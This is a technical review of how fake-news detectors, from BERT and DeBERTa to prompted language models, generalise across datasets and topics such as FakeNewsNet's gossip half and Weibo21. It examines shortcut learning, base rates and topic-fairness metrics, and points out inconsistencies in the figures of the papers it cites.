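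More varied training data helps somewhat. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on about 408,000 articles from NELA-GT-2019, a collection that labels whole publishers as reliable or unreliable. The model scored 0.67 on a Kaggle dataset, 0.60 on FakeNewsNet and 0.96 on ISOT. The ISOT score is weaker evidence that the model generalizes, because ISOT's labels also follow the publisher. On articles collected a year later under the same labelling policy, macro-F1 dropped from 0.79 to 0.61. A change in base rate may again explain part of that drop, because the share of fakes rose from 22 to 52 percent.

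By contrast, *E-CaTCH* (2025) reports 88 to 90 percent accuracy for a model that combines images and text, transferred without further training between Fakeddit and two smaller datasets about India and Covid-19. Macro-F1 would be more informative than accuracy because the datasets have different label proportions. The images may also help in a way that text can't.

The last two designs in Dell'Oglio and colleagues' results may offer the most useful comparison for anyone deploying a detector. DeBERTa scored 0.94 on Cidii when its 2,000 training items included 200 from Cidii, but 0.44 when it trained on about 70,000 items from the other nine datasets. On NDF the two scores were 0.89 and 0.47. In both cases, a small number of labelled examples from the target domain helped far more than a very large number from elsewhere. Neither approach worked on Fakes or LIAR-PLUS.

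MERMAID did best of the trained detectors on six of the ten datasets in the leave-one-dataset-out design. With only 200 items per dataset it was unreliable, scoring 0.25 on Cidii, apparently because its gate sent nearly every text to the same expert.

### Whether a large training pool hides the problem

Dell'Oglio and colleagues conclude that large pooled training sets can partly obscure poor generalisation. They plot each detector's leave-one-dataset-out scores against the size of the training pool, and for BERT and DeBERTa the scores tend to rise with size. This is weak evidence, because the pool is everything except the held-out dataset, and its size varies by less than 1 percent across seven of the ten datasets. The upward trend among those seven must come from something else, such as which datasets are small.

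Their other argument is that differences between detectors are large and statistically significant in the cross-dataset design but mostly disappear in the leave-one-dataset-out design. A larger training pool would narrow the gaps between detectors, but the second design also has only 10 results per detector, compared with 90 in the first, which makes any difference harder to establish. The conclusion still seems right, mainly because DeBERTa scored 0.92 once ISOT dominated the pooled test.

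A separate problem is that the leave-one-dataset-out table gives logistic regression and BERT identical scores on all ten datasets. The per-label results in the supplement match BERT's scores but not logistic regression's. For example, logistic regression's accuracy on ISOT, calculated from the per-label results, is 0.53, but the table lists 0.73. DeBERTa's scores in the table also match the supplement.

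### Subject type and text type

Dell’Oglio and colleagues also grouped the datasets in two ways, to find out which differences make detectors perform worse. Six datasets are "generic", covering politics or mixed subjects, and four are "narrow", covering one event or topic (Cidii, Fakes, Infodemic and NDF). Separately, six contain only full articles, and the others contain short texts or a mixture. The researchers report that training and testing on the same type works best, and that detectors trained on articles do better on short texts than detectors trained on short texts do on articles.

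Their figures for DeBERTa only partly support this. Averaging them over the training datasets of each type gives the following:

| Training datasets | Tested on the same type | Tested on the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Narrow | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Articles | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Short or mixed texts | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Training and testing on the same type of data helps only when the training data are generic or consist of articles. Transfer from short texts to articles is slightly better than the reverse, the opposite of what the researchers report, but all these scores are close to 0.5. A better reading is that DeBERTa transfers badly whatever the data type, and that ten datasets that differ in many ways at once are too few to isolate a cause.

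### Satire and mismatched labels

In the mixed-training tests, Qwen3-32B labelled almost every satirical article in FakeVsSatire fake. The researchers' prompt defines fake news as text that "contains verifiably false information, is intentionally misleading, or lacks credible sources", and satire plainly fits that definition. Qwen's score there therefore reflects a disagreement about what "fake" means more than an inability to recognise satire.

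To check whether satire had distorted their conclusions, the researchers removed FakeVsSatire and Horne from the leave-one-dataset-out training data. Most scores changed little, and the ranking of the detector families stayed the same. The researchers single out two large changes for logistic regression, a loss of 0.21 on ISOT and a gain of 0.15 on NDF, but these appear to come from the duplicated row in the table. DeBERTa, however, gained 0.13 on Cidii and lost 0.09 on Celebrity, although the two removed datasets make up only about 1 percent of the training items. Such large changes after a small edit suggest that differences of less than about 0.1 between trained detectors in this design mean little.

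Mismatched labels could also explain the poor results on LIAR-PLUS, where a half-true statement counts as real. But they can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa reaches only 0.63 on LIAR-PLUS even after training on it. Short political statements usually contain little evidence of whether they are true. DeBERTa also seems to have learned to associate big numbers with fake news. It labelled a true statement that cancer costs over $20 billion a year as fake, with 99.5 percent confidence.

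### How steady the language models really are

Qwen3-32B's median of 0.77 hardly changes across the designs because it is given no examples and learns nothing from the training data, so only the selection of test items changes. Its steadiness is therefore not evidence that it can adapt. The important result is that 0.77 is well above DeBERTa's 0.535 and 0.60 on unseen datasets. Like DeBERTa, Qwen fails in some domains, and its scores in the same-dataset design range from 0.48 on Fakes to 0.94 on Cidii.

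Kishi and colleagues gave two other language models the same task without examples, and both did less well. Llama 3.1 had macro-F1 scores of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.85 on the Kaggle dataset, FakeNewsNet and ISOT. GPT-OSS-20B had scores of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.64 and strongly tended to answer "fake".

The more serious worry is that the language models' training data already contained the answers. None of the ten datasets covers anything later than 2021, and Qwen3 dates from 2025, so its training text could easily have included the claims, the fact-checks or the datasets themselves. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the effect is probably limited because the language models did somewhat worse when their prompts contained examples from other datasets. That argument isn't convincing, because misleading examples could also lower the score of a model that had memorized the answers. The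 researchers suggest testing only on items published after a model's training data end, which seems the right remedy. Until someone does that, 0.77 is best read as a score on news from 2021 or earlier.

The examples in the prompt also provide a small test of shortcut learning. Llama3-8B scored 0.73 on ISOT without examples and 0.88 with six examples from ISOT. Six articles are enough to show the model that the real articles read like news agency reports, but too few to teach it many facts about the world.

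### Reversing a shortcut on purpose

Failure on a new dataset doesn't show which shortcut a detector was using. *Truth over Tricks* tests one cue at a time by rearranging the data so that the cue points to one label in training and to the other in testing. A detector that ignored the cue would lose no accuracy, while one that relied on it completely would get everything wrong.

They first did this with cues that occur naturally in 16 datasets. When they reversed the link between topic and label, DeBERTa's accuracy fell on 12 datasets, rose on two and stayed the same on two. On the Chinese dataset Tianchi, it dropped from 80.7 to 35.1 percent. Some of these test sets must have been very small, though, because the scores of 78.9 and 52.6 percent on one Twitter dataset are what 15 and 10 right answers out of 19 would give.

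They then created cues by having a language model rewrite the items, for instance in simple or complex words. DeBERTa's average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 80.2 percent to 6.4 percent when the reversed cue was word choice, and to 6.7 percent when it was formal or informal tone. Three detectors with built-in methods against such biases did only a little better, at 7 to 16 percent on these two cues. Rewriting the texts to sound like authors of a particular age or gender had little effect, but expert annotators could hardly recognise the intended traits, so there was almost no cue to learn.

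Two language models, Mistral and Llama 3, stayed between 52 and 57 percent throughout. The researchers call them robust, but these models had not trained on the rearranged data and so could not have learned the cue from it. Their scores also had little room to fall, since they were only 54 and 59 percent on the original texts. The experiment is more extreme than what a detector would ordinarily face, because real datasets seldom link a cue and a label so tightly, though ISOT does.

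### A truth signal inside the model

A language model's internal state might be a better guide than wording. Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, tested this idea on 11 small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each training claim they wrote two prompts, one ending with the answer "true" and the other with "false". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, at the end of each prompt. The average difference between the two sets of activations is what they call a falsehood direction. They then measure a new claim's position along that direction as a single number, which a small classifier trained on labelled claims turns into a verdict.

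Barcelos and colleagues did this separately for AVeriTeC, LIAR and FACTors, a collection of more than 118,000 claims from 39 fact-checking organisations, and then applied the direction from each dataset to the other two. The results depended on which dataset the direction came from, which suggests that the models don't represent truth in one general way. The direction from AVeriTeC lost up to 20 percent of its accuracy on FACTors and gave inconsistent results on LIAR. Between LIAR and FACTors the loss was 5 to 10 percent either way, and larger models generally lost less. They attribute the difference to AVeriTeC's verdicts, which depend on web evidence that the wording of a claim may not reflect. They also mention that more of AVeriTeC's claims are false.

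The smaller losses may be due to chance. Each test set had only 100 claims, so at an accuracy of about 70 percent the sampling error is close to 5 points, about as large as the loss between LIAR and FACTors. A loss of 20 percent is about 14 points, which is harder to explain by chance. The paper's text also reports scores for LIAR that its table lists under FACTors, so it is unclear which of the two datasets the method handles better.

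## Political news against celebrity gossip

The ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues compared differ in many ways besides subject. FakeNewsNet looks like a cleaner test of subject because it is one collection that covers both politics and entertainment. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (*FakeNewsNet*, 2018) built it from the verdicts of two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact for politics and GossipCop for celebrity news.

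| | Political half | Entertainment half |
|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 432 | 5,323 |
| Real articles | 624 | 16,817 |
| Base rate (share fake) | 41% | 24% |
| Fake articles with an image | 78% | 31% |
| Real articles with an image | 72% | 99.7% |

Entertainment articles make up 95 percent of the collection, so a pooled score almost entirely reflects performance on celebrity news. A detector that always answers "real" is 59 percent accurate on the political articles and 76 percent accurate on the entertainment articles.

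### Where the real celebrity stories came from

GossipCop rated stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real), and Shu and colleagues counted any score below 5 as fake. About 90 percent of the scores were below 5 because the site's purpose was to expose false stories. To get enough real ones, they collected articles from E! Online, a well-known entertainment news site, and labelled all of them real, so "real" in this half of the collection means that E! Online published the story.

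The fake articles were harder to find, because GossipCop did not explicitly link to the stories it debunked. Shu and colleagues took GossipCop's headline, removed the negative words and searched the web for the remaining words. A headline saying that an actress was "NOT" wearing a certain engagement ring became a search for the actress wearing it. Such a search could easily return another outlet's version of the rumour or an article reporting the denial, and either would be labelled "fake".

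A classifier trained on the gossip half could learn to recognise E! Online's house style rather than whether a story is true, much as classifiers trained on ISOT learn to recognise Reuters. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, found that classifiers can do well on large news datasets by memorising which site goes with which label. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percent for every model they tested when no site appeared in both the training and the test data. The gossip half can't be split this way, because all its real articles come from one site.

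Whether an article has an image is an even cruder cue. A rule that labels articles with an image as real and all others as fake would correctly label 92 percent of the articles in the entertainment half, with an F1 of 0.81 on fake articles. The same rule would be useless on the political half. A text-only detector can't use this cue, but a detector that combines text and images could.

Shu and colleagues' own text classifiers don't seem to have benefited much from any shortcut. Gossip was not the harder subject in these first tests. The best classifier on gossip, a neural network, had an accuracy of 0.72 on gossip and 0.63 on politics. Logistic regression scored about 0.65 on gossip and 0.64 on politics. The reported precision and recall imply that about half of the gossip test set was fake, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

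### Early tests across subjects

Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, had already tested whether a detector trained on some subjects works on others. They collected 240 real stories, 40 from each of six topics, and paid crowd workers to write a fake version of each one. They trained a simple classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. One version used only readability measures such as word length. Another used LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. A third combined both with word counts, punctuation and syntax.

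| Topic left out of training | Readability | LIWC | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Business | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Sports | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Politics | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Entertainment | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites this experiment as showing that politics transfers well and entertainment badly. That is true with readability features, but with all features the two topics tie at 0.75. Each topic has only 80 articles, so the sampling error is about 5 points, and the LIWC difference of 3 points is within that error. The very high readability scores are also suspicious because journalists wrote the real stories and crowd workers wrote the fake ones, so the scores may mostly reflect who wrote the text.

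Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also built the Celebrity dataset from online magazines and tabloids, with 100 fake articles and a real article on a related story for each. They checked the claims against gossip-checking sites, including GossipCop, and other sources. A classifier using all features had an accuracy of 0.73 when trained and tested on Celebrity. One trained on the crowd workers' stories got 0.51 on Celebrity and labelled almost everything real. One trained on Celebrity got 0.56 on the crowd workers' stories. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2020) reports a similar drop when neural networks are trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other.

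Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019), in *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, used "domain" to mean dataset. The crowd workers' stories were one of their four datasets, and they give no separate score for entertainment. Their classifiers used 279 features of style, such as types of verb and readability, in the hope that these would carry over between subjects better than individual words. These are the accuracies of XGBoost, the strongest of their four classifiers on familiar data:

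| Trained on | Crowd workers' stories | Kaggle | LIAR | Buzzfeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' stories | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Kaggle | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| LIAR | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Buzzfeed | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

XGBoost averaged 0.80 on the dataset it trained on and 0.51 on the others. The 0.65 in the LIAR column is little better than always answering "false", because Janicka and colleagues kept only the statements rated true, false or "pants on fire", and 63 percent of those are false. The score of 0.35 on Buzzfeed is well below guessing, which suggests that some cue from the Kaggle data pointed the opposite way there. Style features generalized no better than words, but the experiment doesn't establish whether subject was the reason, since the datasets also differ in length, source and labelling.

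### Newer systems on the two halves

Recent systems do score lower on the entertainment half of FakeNewsNet. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ZoFia*, tested a system that picks out the main names in an article and searches Wikipedia and the web for them. Several copies of a language model then analyse the article and debate it before another copy gives the verdict. These are its scores in percent with three different underlying models:

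| Underlying model | Accuracy, politics | Accuracy, gossip | Macro-F1, politics | Macro-F1, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 69.7 | 81.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3 | 68.9 | 75.2 | 56.2 |

Wu and colleagues list 14 other results, and every one has a lower F1 on gossip than on politics. I would not rely on the size of those gaps, because some of the figures can't be correct as labelled. For example, DeepSeek-V3 on its own is listed with an accuracy of 79.0 percent and a macro-F1 of 40.2 on politics, but with two labels a macro-F1 can't fall below about 44 at that accuracy.

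A difference in the share of fake articles is unlikely to explain ZoFia's gap. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of fake articles and recognises 90 percent of real ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.76 whether 41 percent or 24 percent of the articles are fake, though its F1 on fake articles alone falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

Accuracy can hide poor detection of fake gossip. *FactGuard* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini has higher accuracy on GossipCop (0.845) than on a Chinese dataset (0.746), but a lower F1 on fake items (0.472 against 0.670). BERT, trained on GossipCop, does better on the fake items there, but its F1 is still only 0.615.

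*Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 81 percent accurate on political news and 68 percent on celebrity gossip. The model correctly identified about 95 percent of the real articles in both categories and 64 percent of the fake political articles. If half of the gossip sample was fake, as in the paper's repeated tests, the model detected only about 40 percent of the fake gossip.

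Lai measured the opposite error, real articles labelled fake, using only the GossipCop half to avoid comparing two collections. The test used 1,421 gossip articles and 379 "hard news" articles, all real, with the hard news including a report on new rules for the Oscars. The models saw only the text of each article. GPT-5.2 labelled 20.9 percent of the gossip and 12.1 percent of the hard news as fake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5 and 7.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors, with no clear gap between gossip and hard news.

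Lai's comparison is flawed because the two groups of articles differ in tone by construction. DeepSeek-V3.2 sorted them using instructions that described hard news as having a "factual, neutral tone" and gossip as "exaggerated" and "hyperbolic", so any model that distrusts exaggeration would show a gap. Lai tested tone separately by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 gossip articles as hard news. The share labelled fake stayed at 10 percent for DeepSeek and rose from 22 to 32 percent for GPT-5.2. But the rewrites were about 40 percent shorter and kept only about half of the names, so they may have lost the details that made the stories credible.

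*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives scores by topic, but for a different task. It tested 15 language models on fake stories from Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' two datasets, each shown with its real counterpart. The models had to mark the false passages and name the kind of falsehood in each. DeepSeek's reasoning model marked exact passages with an F1 of 0.37 on politics, 0.33 on entertainment and 0.35 on celebrities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the kind of falsehood correctly 74 percent of the time on politics, 87 percent on entertainment and 82 percent on celebrities.

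Those topic scores seem to come from very small samples, since every accuracy for naming the kind of falsehood is a multiple of 1/39. They must also cover different data from the overall scores. Qwen3-14B in reasoning mode has an overall accuracy of 0.543 but a lowest topic accuracy of 0.564, and an average can't be lower than all its parts. The topic scores are therefore weak evidence on whether gossip is harder than politics, and they don't measure the accuracy of true-or-false verdicts.

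### Too little evidence, or weak labels?

Entertainment claims are hard to label because they often concern private life. In the example pair from Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, the real article about a celebrity marriage relies on an unnamed "family source", and the fake one quotes an unnamed "insider". Representatives deny the fake story, but they would also have a reason to deny a true one. Publisher reputation is an imperfect guide too. Lai notes that the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, broke the true story of the politician John Edwards's affair after mainstream outlets had declined to pursue it.

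Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores on GossipCop to subjectivity and factual ambiguity, in effect because gossip contains little that can be checked. Lai's reading of 85 false positives gives this some support. In 35 of them, the model's stated reason was wholly or partly that private matters can't be verified. In another 21, the only reason was distrust of entertainment journalism in general. However, a single analyst coded the cases, which were a convenience sample, and a model's stated reason may not be the actual cause of its answer.

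Web search helped somewhat on gossip, which suggests that a shortage of evidence is not the whole problem. Removing all search from ZoFia lowered its macro-F1 on gossip from 61.2 to 58.3 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 59.1 to 50.9 with Qwen3-32B. Search might have helped more under other rules, because Wu and colleagues excluded news sites, fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the day of the article to avoid leaking the answers. One would expect news sites to confirm or deny a celebrity story, so part of the shortage of evidence comes from the test itself. They did not run the same comparison on the political half, so it is unclear whether search helps more there.

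The argument that GossipCop's labels are weak starts with how Shu and colleagues collected the articles. Lai also found opinion pieces and promotional coverage in the dataset and left them out. Labelling an advertisement for a clothing line "real" does not show whether its claims are true. Low detection rates for fake articles would also make sense if some "fake" articles only report a denial. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught just 51.3 percent of 347 fake entertainment articles in Lai's test, although a model would also miss well-written gossip that it could not check.

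The Celebrity dataset comes closest to testing gossip with better labels. Two people who judged its articles without looking anything up were right 80 and 77 percent of the time, but only 71 and 70 percent of the time on the crowd workers' stories. In Dell'Oglio and colleagues' mixed-training tests, DeBERTa and Qwen3-32B each did about as well on Celebrity as on a set of political articles. This supports the weak-labels explanation but doesn't settle it, because Pérez-Rosas and colleagues needed stories they could check against other sources, which probably kept out the uncheckable gossip that causes problems in GossipCop.

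The way GossipCop's articles were gathered seems the more likely cause of most of the gap, and unverifiable private claims probably account for some of the real stories that language models call fake. The choice of model also matters. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as an entertainment fact-checker corrected 77 of 155 false positives without lowering its detection of fakes, but a similar prompt barely helped GPT-5.2. Even the DeepSeek result may partly be noise, because 94 of its 249 original false positives changed to "real" when Lai ran the same prompt again. Neither Lai nor Wu and colleagues rechecked GossipCop's labels. If fact-checkers rechecked a few hundred articles, that would separate the effect of how the articles were gathered from the effect of unverifiable claims better than testing another model would.

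## Nine topics on the Chinese platform Weibo

FakeNewsNet covers only two subjects, and their articles were collected in different ways. In *MDFEND*, Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021) built Weibo21, a dataset that covers nine subjects on one platform. It contains 9,128 posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, dated December 2014 to March 2021. In this section, "domain" means the topic of a post. Ten annotators independently chose a topic for every post, then discussed any post on which eight or fewer of them agreed.

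Weibo's management centre had officially ruled that the fake posts were misinformation. The real posts had passed a check by NewsVerify, a service that looks for suspicious Weibo posts and verifies them. Neither group is a random sample of posts on the platform.

| Topic | Real | Fake | Base rate (share fake) | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 143 | 93 | 39% | 61% |
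| Military | 121 | 222 | 65% | 65% |
| Education | 243 | 248 | 51% | 51% |
| Disasters | 185 | 591 | 76% | 76% |
| Politics | 306 | 546 | 64% | 64% |
| Health | 485 | 515 | 52% | 52% |
| Finance | 959 | 362 | 27% | 73% |
| Entertainment | 1,000 | 440 | 31% | 69% |
| Society | 1,198 | 1,471 | 55% | 55% |
| All | 4,640 | 4,488 | 49% | 51% |

A system that gave every post the more common label for its topic would classify 5,695 posts correctly, or 62.4 percent. Labeling every post real would be correct for 50.8 percent. Using only the topic is the same shortcut as in the invented health and politics example, this time with real data. If the system scored each post by its topic's base rate, the pooled AUC would be 0.67, although the AUC within every topic would be 0.5.

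### How a multi-domain model uses the topic

MDFEND, the detector that Nan and colleagues trained on these posts, receives the text of a post and its topic label. It then works as follows:

1. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers, and a small network condenses these into one list for the whole post.
2. The model looks up a list of numbers that stands for the topic. It learns these nine lists during training.
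3. Several "expert" networks read the post, and each produces its own summary of it. Every expert is a TextCNN, a small network that looks for informative short sequences of words.
4. A gate, which is another small network, reads the lists for the post and the topic and gives each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1.
5. The model averages the experts' summaries using these weights, and a final classifier turns the average into a probability that the post is fake.

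The average is v = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_T r_T, where rᵢ is the summary from expert *i* and aᵢ is its weight. Suppose the gate gives three experts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a finance post but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a disaster post. The same sentence then has a different average in each topic and can get a different verdict. MERMAID has a similar design.

The experts have no assigned specialities. The model can also learn how often posts on each topic are fake, because leaning towards "real" on doubtful finance posts lowers its training error.

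The table below gives F1 scores, which appear to be macro-F1, for MDFEND and for a plain TextCNN trained in two ways.

| Topic | A separate TextCNN per topic | One TextCNN for all topics | MDFEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.830 |
| Military | 0.778 | 0.884 | 0.939 |
| Education | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Disasters | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Politics | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.887 |
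| Health | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Finance | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.895 |
| Entertainment | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.907 |
| Society | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.898 |
| Plain average of the nine | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.899 |
| All posts pooled | not given | 0.869 | 0.914 |

MDFEND's overall score of 0.914 is higher than its score on seven of the nine topics. This can happen because, at the same accuracy, macro-F1 is lower when one label is much rarer than the other, as it is in finance and disasters but not in the pooled set.

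Training on all topics together improves results less than Nan and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it works much better than training on one at a time. For TextCNN, they compare 0.838, a plain average across topics, with 0.869, a pooled score. When both figures are plain averages, the gain is only from 0.838 to 0.840. For BERT, the gain shrinks from 5 points to 3. Training on all topics did help the smallest topics in some cases (military rose by 11 points for TextCNN), but TextCNN got worse on seven of the nine topics.

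Science is MDFEND's weakest topic. MMOE, an older design with experts and gates, scored higher on it (0.876) despite a lower overall score. The gap may not mean much, because the official test split has only 48 science posts (*MANTIS*, 2026) and each one changes accuracy by about 2 points.

*FuDFEND* (2022) points out that MDFEND also needs somebody to assign a topic to every post, and proposes letting a post belong partly to several topics. M³FEND, the model in *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* (2022), stores information about each topic in a memory bank and uses it to fill out incomplete topic labels. Researchers still use MDFEND's basic design, for example in *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

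### Which posts the models get wrong

Li, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection*, measured two kinds of error separately on four topics with uneven labels: flagging honest posts and missing false ones. An F1 score doesn't distinguish between them.

| Topic | Base rate | MDFEND: real posts flagged | MDFEND: fakes missed | M³FEND: real posts flagged | M³FEND: fakes missed |
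|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 76% | 14.7% | 5.7% | 20.6% | 4.1% |
| Politics | 64% | 17.1% | 5.9% | 23.1% | 4.2% |
| Finance | 27% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| Entertainment | 31% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 2.5% | 14.3% |

Both models lean towards the more common label. M³FEND, which had the better overall F1, flagged about one in five real disaster posts as fake. Li, Feng and colleagues warn that such errors could delay people's response to danger. The percentages match a test set with only 34 real disaster posts, of which M³FEND flagged seven and MDFEND five. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but all four models tested show the contrast between disasters and politics on one side and finance and entertainment on the other.

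Their measure of this bias adds up how far each topic's error rate is from the overall one:

FPED = Σ_d |FPR − FPR_d| and FNED = Σ_d |FNR − FNR_d|

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates over all posts, and FPR_d and FNR_d are the rates within topic *d*. If a model flags 8 percent of all real posts but 20 percent of real disaster posts, disasters add 0.12 to FPED. Total is the sum of FPED and FNED, and a Total of 0 means that every topic has the same error rates.

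To lower it, Li, Feng and colleagues train a "student" network to imitate two "teachers". One teacher learned to detect fakes using internal features from which another network could not recover the topic. The other, M³FEND, uses topic information. During training, the method shifts weight between the teachers based on how the student's F1 and Total are changing.

| Model | F1 | FNED | FPED | Total |
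|---|---|---|---|---|
| M³FEND | 0.921 | 0.587 | 0.510 | 1.097 |
| Student without teachers | 0.914 | 0.716 | 0.406 | 1.122 |
| Student trained to hide the topic | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.335 | 0.676 |
| Student with both teachers | 0.929 | 0.345 | 0.404 | 0.748 |

The student with both teachers cut Total by about a third compared with M³FEND and had a slightly higher F1. On English data that combined FakeNewsNet with Covid-19 posts, Total fell by more than half, from 0.587 to 0.270, but F1 dropped from 0.845 to 0.836.

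These gains are hard to interpret because Total adds up absolute differences. Chance variation in small topics therefore raises it instead of cancelling out. A rough calculation for a test set of this size suggests that a detector with true error rates of 8 percent in every topic would still have a Total of about 0.45. Most of the 0.75 that remains after the dual-teacher method could therefore be noise. The drop from 1.10 to 0.75 still looks real, since it covers a large part of the distance to 0.45.

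### Newer systems

Lu, Tong and Ye (2025), in *DAMMFND*, used images as well as text and tested their model on Weibo21 and an older collection called Weibo. They argue that one topic label per post is often inaccurate, since a story about a new technology may also be about the economy. Their model splits its representation of a post into a part trained to predict the topic and a part trained to carry no information about it. The topic part helps set the weights given to the text, the image and the combination of the two. Overall F1 on Weibo21 was 0.947, with topic scores from 0.917 (society) to 0.990 (entertainment). On the older collection, overall F1 was 0.943, but politics scored only 0.822 and science 0.853. *When Local Semantics Disagree* (2026) has since reported 95.4 percent on Weibo21.

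Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, reran DAMMFND beside their own model, EGMD. Both averaged about 91.6 percent accuracy on Weibo21, but EGMD scored 89.7 percent on its worst topic and DAMMFND scored 87.0. DAMMFND's worst topic in the rerun was military, where its original F1 was 0.953. The most striking gap in the paper is for MMDFND, another model that combines text and images, which scored 97.4 percent on military and 75.0 percent on science. Those figures would match 37 correct answers out of 38 and 21 out of 28. A worst-topic score is worth reporting, but with so few items per topic, which topic comes out worst is partly luck.

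Feng and colleagues also trained DAMMFND on the older Weibo collection and tested it on Weibo21. Accuracy fell to 76.7 percent, yet Total improved from 0.930 to 0.628. A model can evidently score as fairer on Total while misclassifying many more posts, so the measure means little without accuracy.

*A Multi-Agent Framework with Automated Decision Rule Optimization for Cross-Domain Misinformation Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called MARO. Its test is harder because it has no labelled examples from the topic it is judged on. Several copies of a language model examine a post's language, the comments under it, and evidence from Google and Wikipedia. Another copy writes decision rules, tries them on the other eight topics and keeps refining the ones that score best. A vote among the three best rules then decides whether each post is misinformation.

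Using GPT-3.5, MARO averaged 74.6 percent accuracy over the nine topics of Weibo21. It did far better than always choosing each topic's more common label on health (81.9 against 51.5 percent) and education (74.8 against 50.5), but slightly worse on finance (71.5 against 72.6) and entertainment (67.5 against 69.4). That comparison is a little unfair to MARO, because a system new to finance has no information showing that most finance posts in the dataset are real. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reported average is 85.0 percent, but the paper prints identical scores for politics and military, and for society and science, so its topic results for that model are unreliable. Both underlying models are now old.

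Li, Wang and colleagues also used AMTCele, which combines the crowd workers' stories and the Celebrity articles of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues. Half the items in every category are fake, so a detector can't raise its score by guessing the more common label. MARO was again weakest on entertainment (66.8 percent) and celebrities (68.8), and strongest on business (85.5).

*MANTIS* sampled 75 real and 75 fake posts per topic from Weibo21, so a model could not gain accuracy by guessing a topic's more common label. Four small language models with no training on the task classified 65 to 77 percent of the original posts correctly. In results that also include reworded versions of each post, military posts were easier than average to classify, and education and disaster posts were harder. The differences between topics were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.006 for accuracy). Some topics are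 therefore harder even when real and fake posts are equally common.

### Should a detector use the topic?

A detector that ignores how often posts on each topic are fake will make more mistakes on the mix of posts it was trained for. In Weibo21 the odds that a disaster post is fake are 591 to 185, or about 3.2 to 1, while the odds that a finance post is real are about 2.6 to 1. If the wording of a post points neither way, the most accurate answer is "fake" for a disaster post and "real" for a finance post. To be labelled real, an honest report of a flood therefore needs wording that is more than 3.2 times as common in real posts as in fake ones, because most of the other disaster posts are fake.

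A detector with equal error rates across topics can still have less reliable flags in some topics than in others. Suppose it misses 5 percent of fakes and flags 10 percent of real posts in every topic, so that its Total is 0. With the base rates in Weibo21, about 3 percent of flagged disaster posts would be real, compared with about 22 percent of flagged finance posts. People whose finance posts were flagged could reasonably call that unfair. A detector that makes mistakes generally can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags when base rates differ, so someone has to choose which matters more.

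The stronger objection to using the topic is that these base rates describe how researchers collected posts. They vary a lot between the three Weibo collections that Feng and colleagues tabulate, the last of which they built by adding posts to small topics and removing some from the largest:

| Topic | Fake in Weibo | Fake in Weibo21 | Fake in Weibo_Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 43% | 65% | 24% |
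| Health | 74% | 52% | 57% |
| Finance | 51% | 27% | 29% |
| Science | 40% | 39% | 20% |
| Entertainment | 31% | 30% | 30% |

A detector that learned from Weibo21 to distrust military posts would be biased in the wrong direction on Weibo_Balanced. EGMD's Total fell from 0.542 to 0.338 there, and Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that uneven topic sizes are a major cause of bias. That conclusion is less certain because the new collection also changed the base rates, and its larger slices would lower Total by themselves. DAMMFND's Total did not change.

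Detectors lose fairly little accuracy without the correct topic. Hiding the topic from the student network lowered F1 from 0.914 to 0.897. When Feng and colleagues gave EGMD random topic labels at test time, its accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.3 percent.

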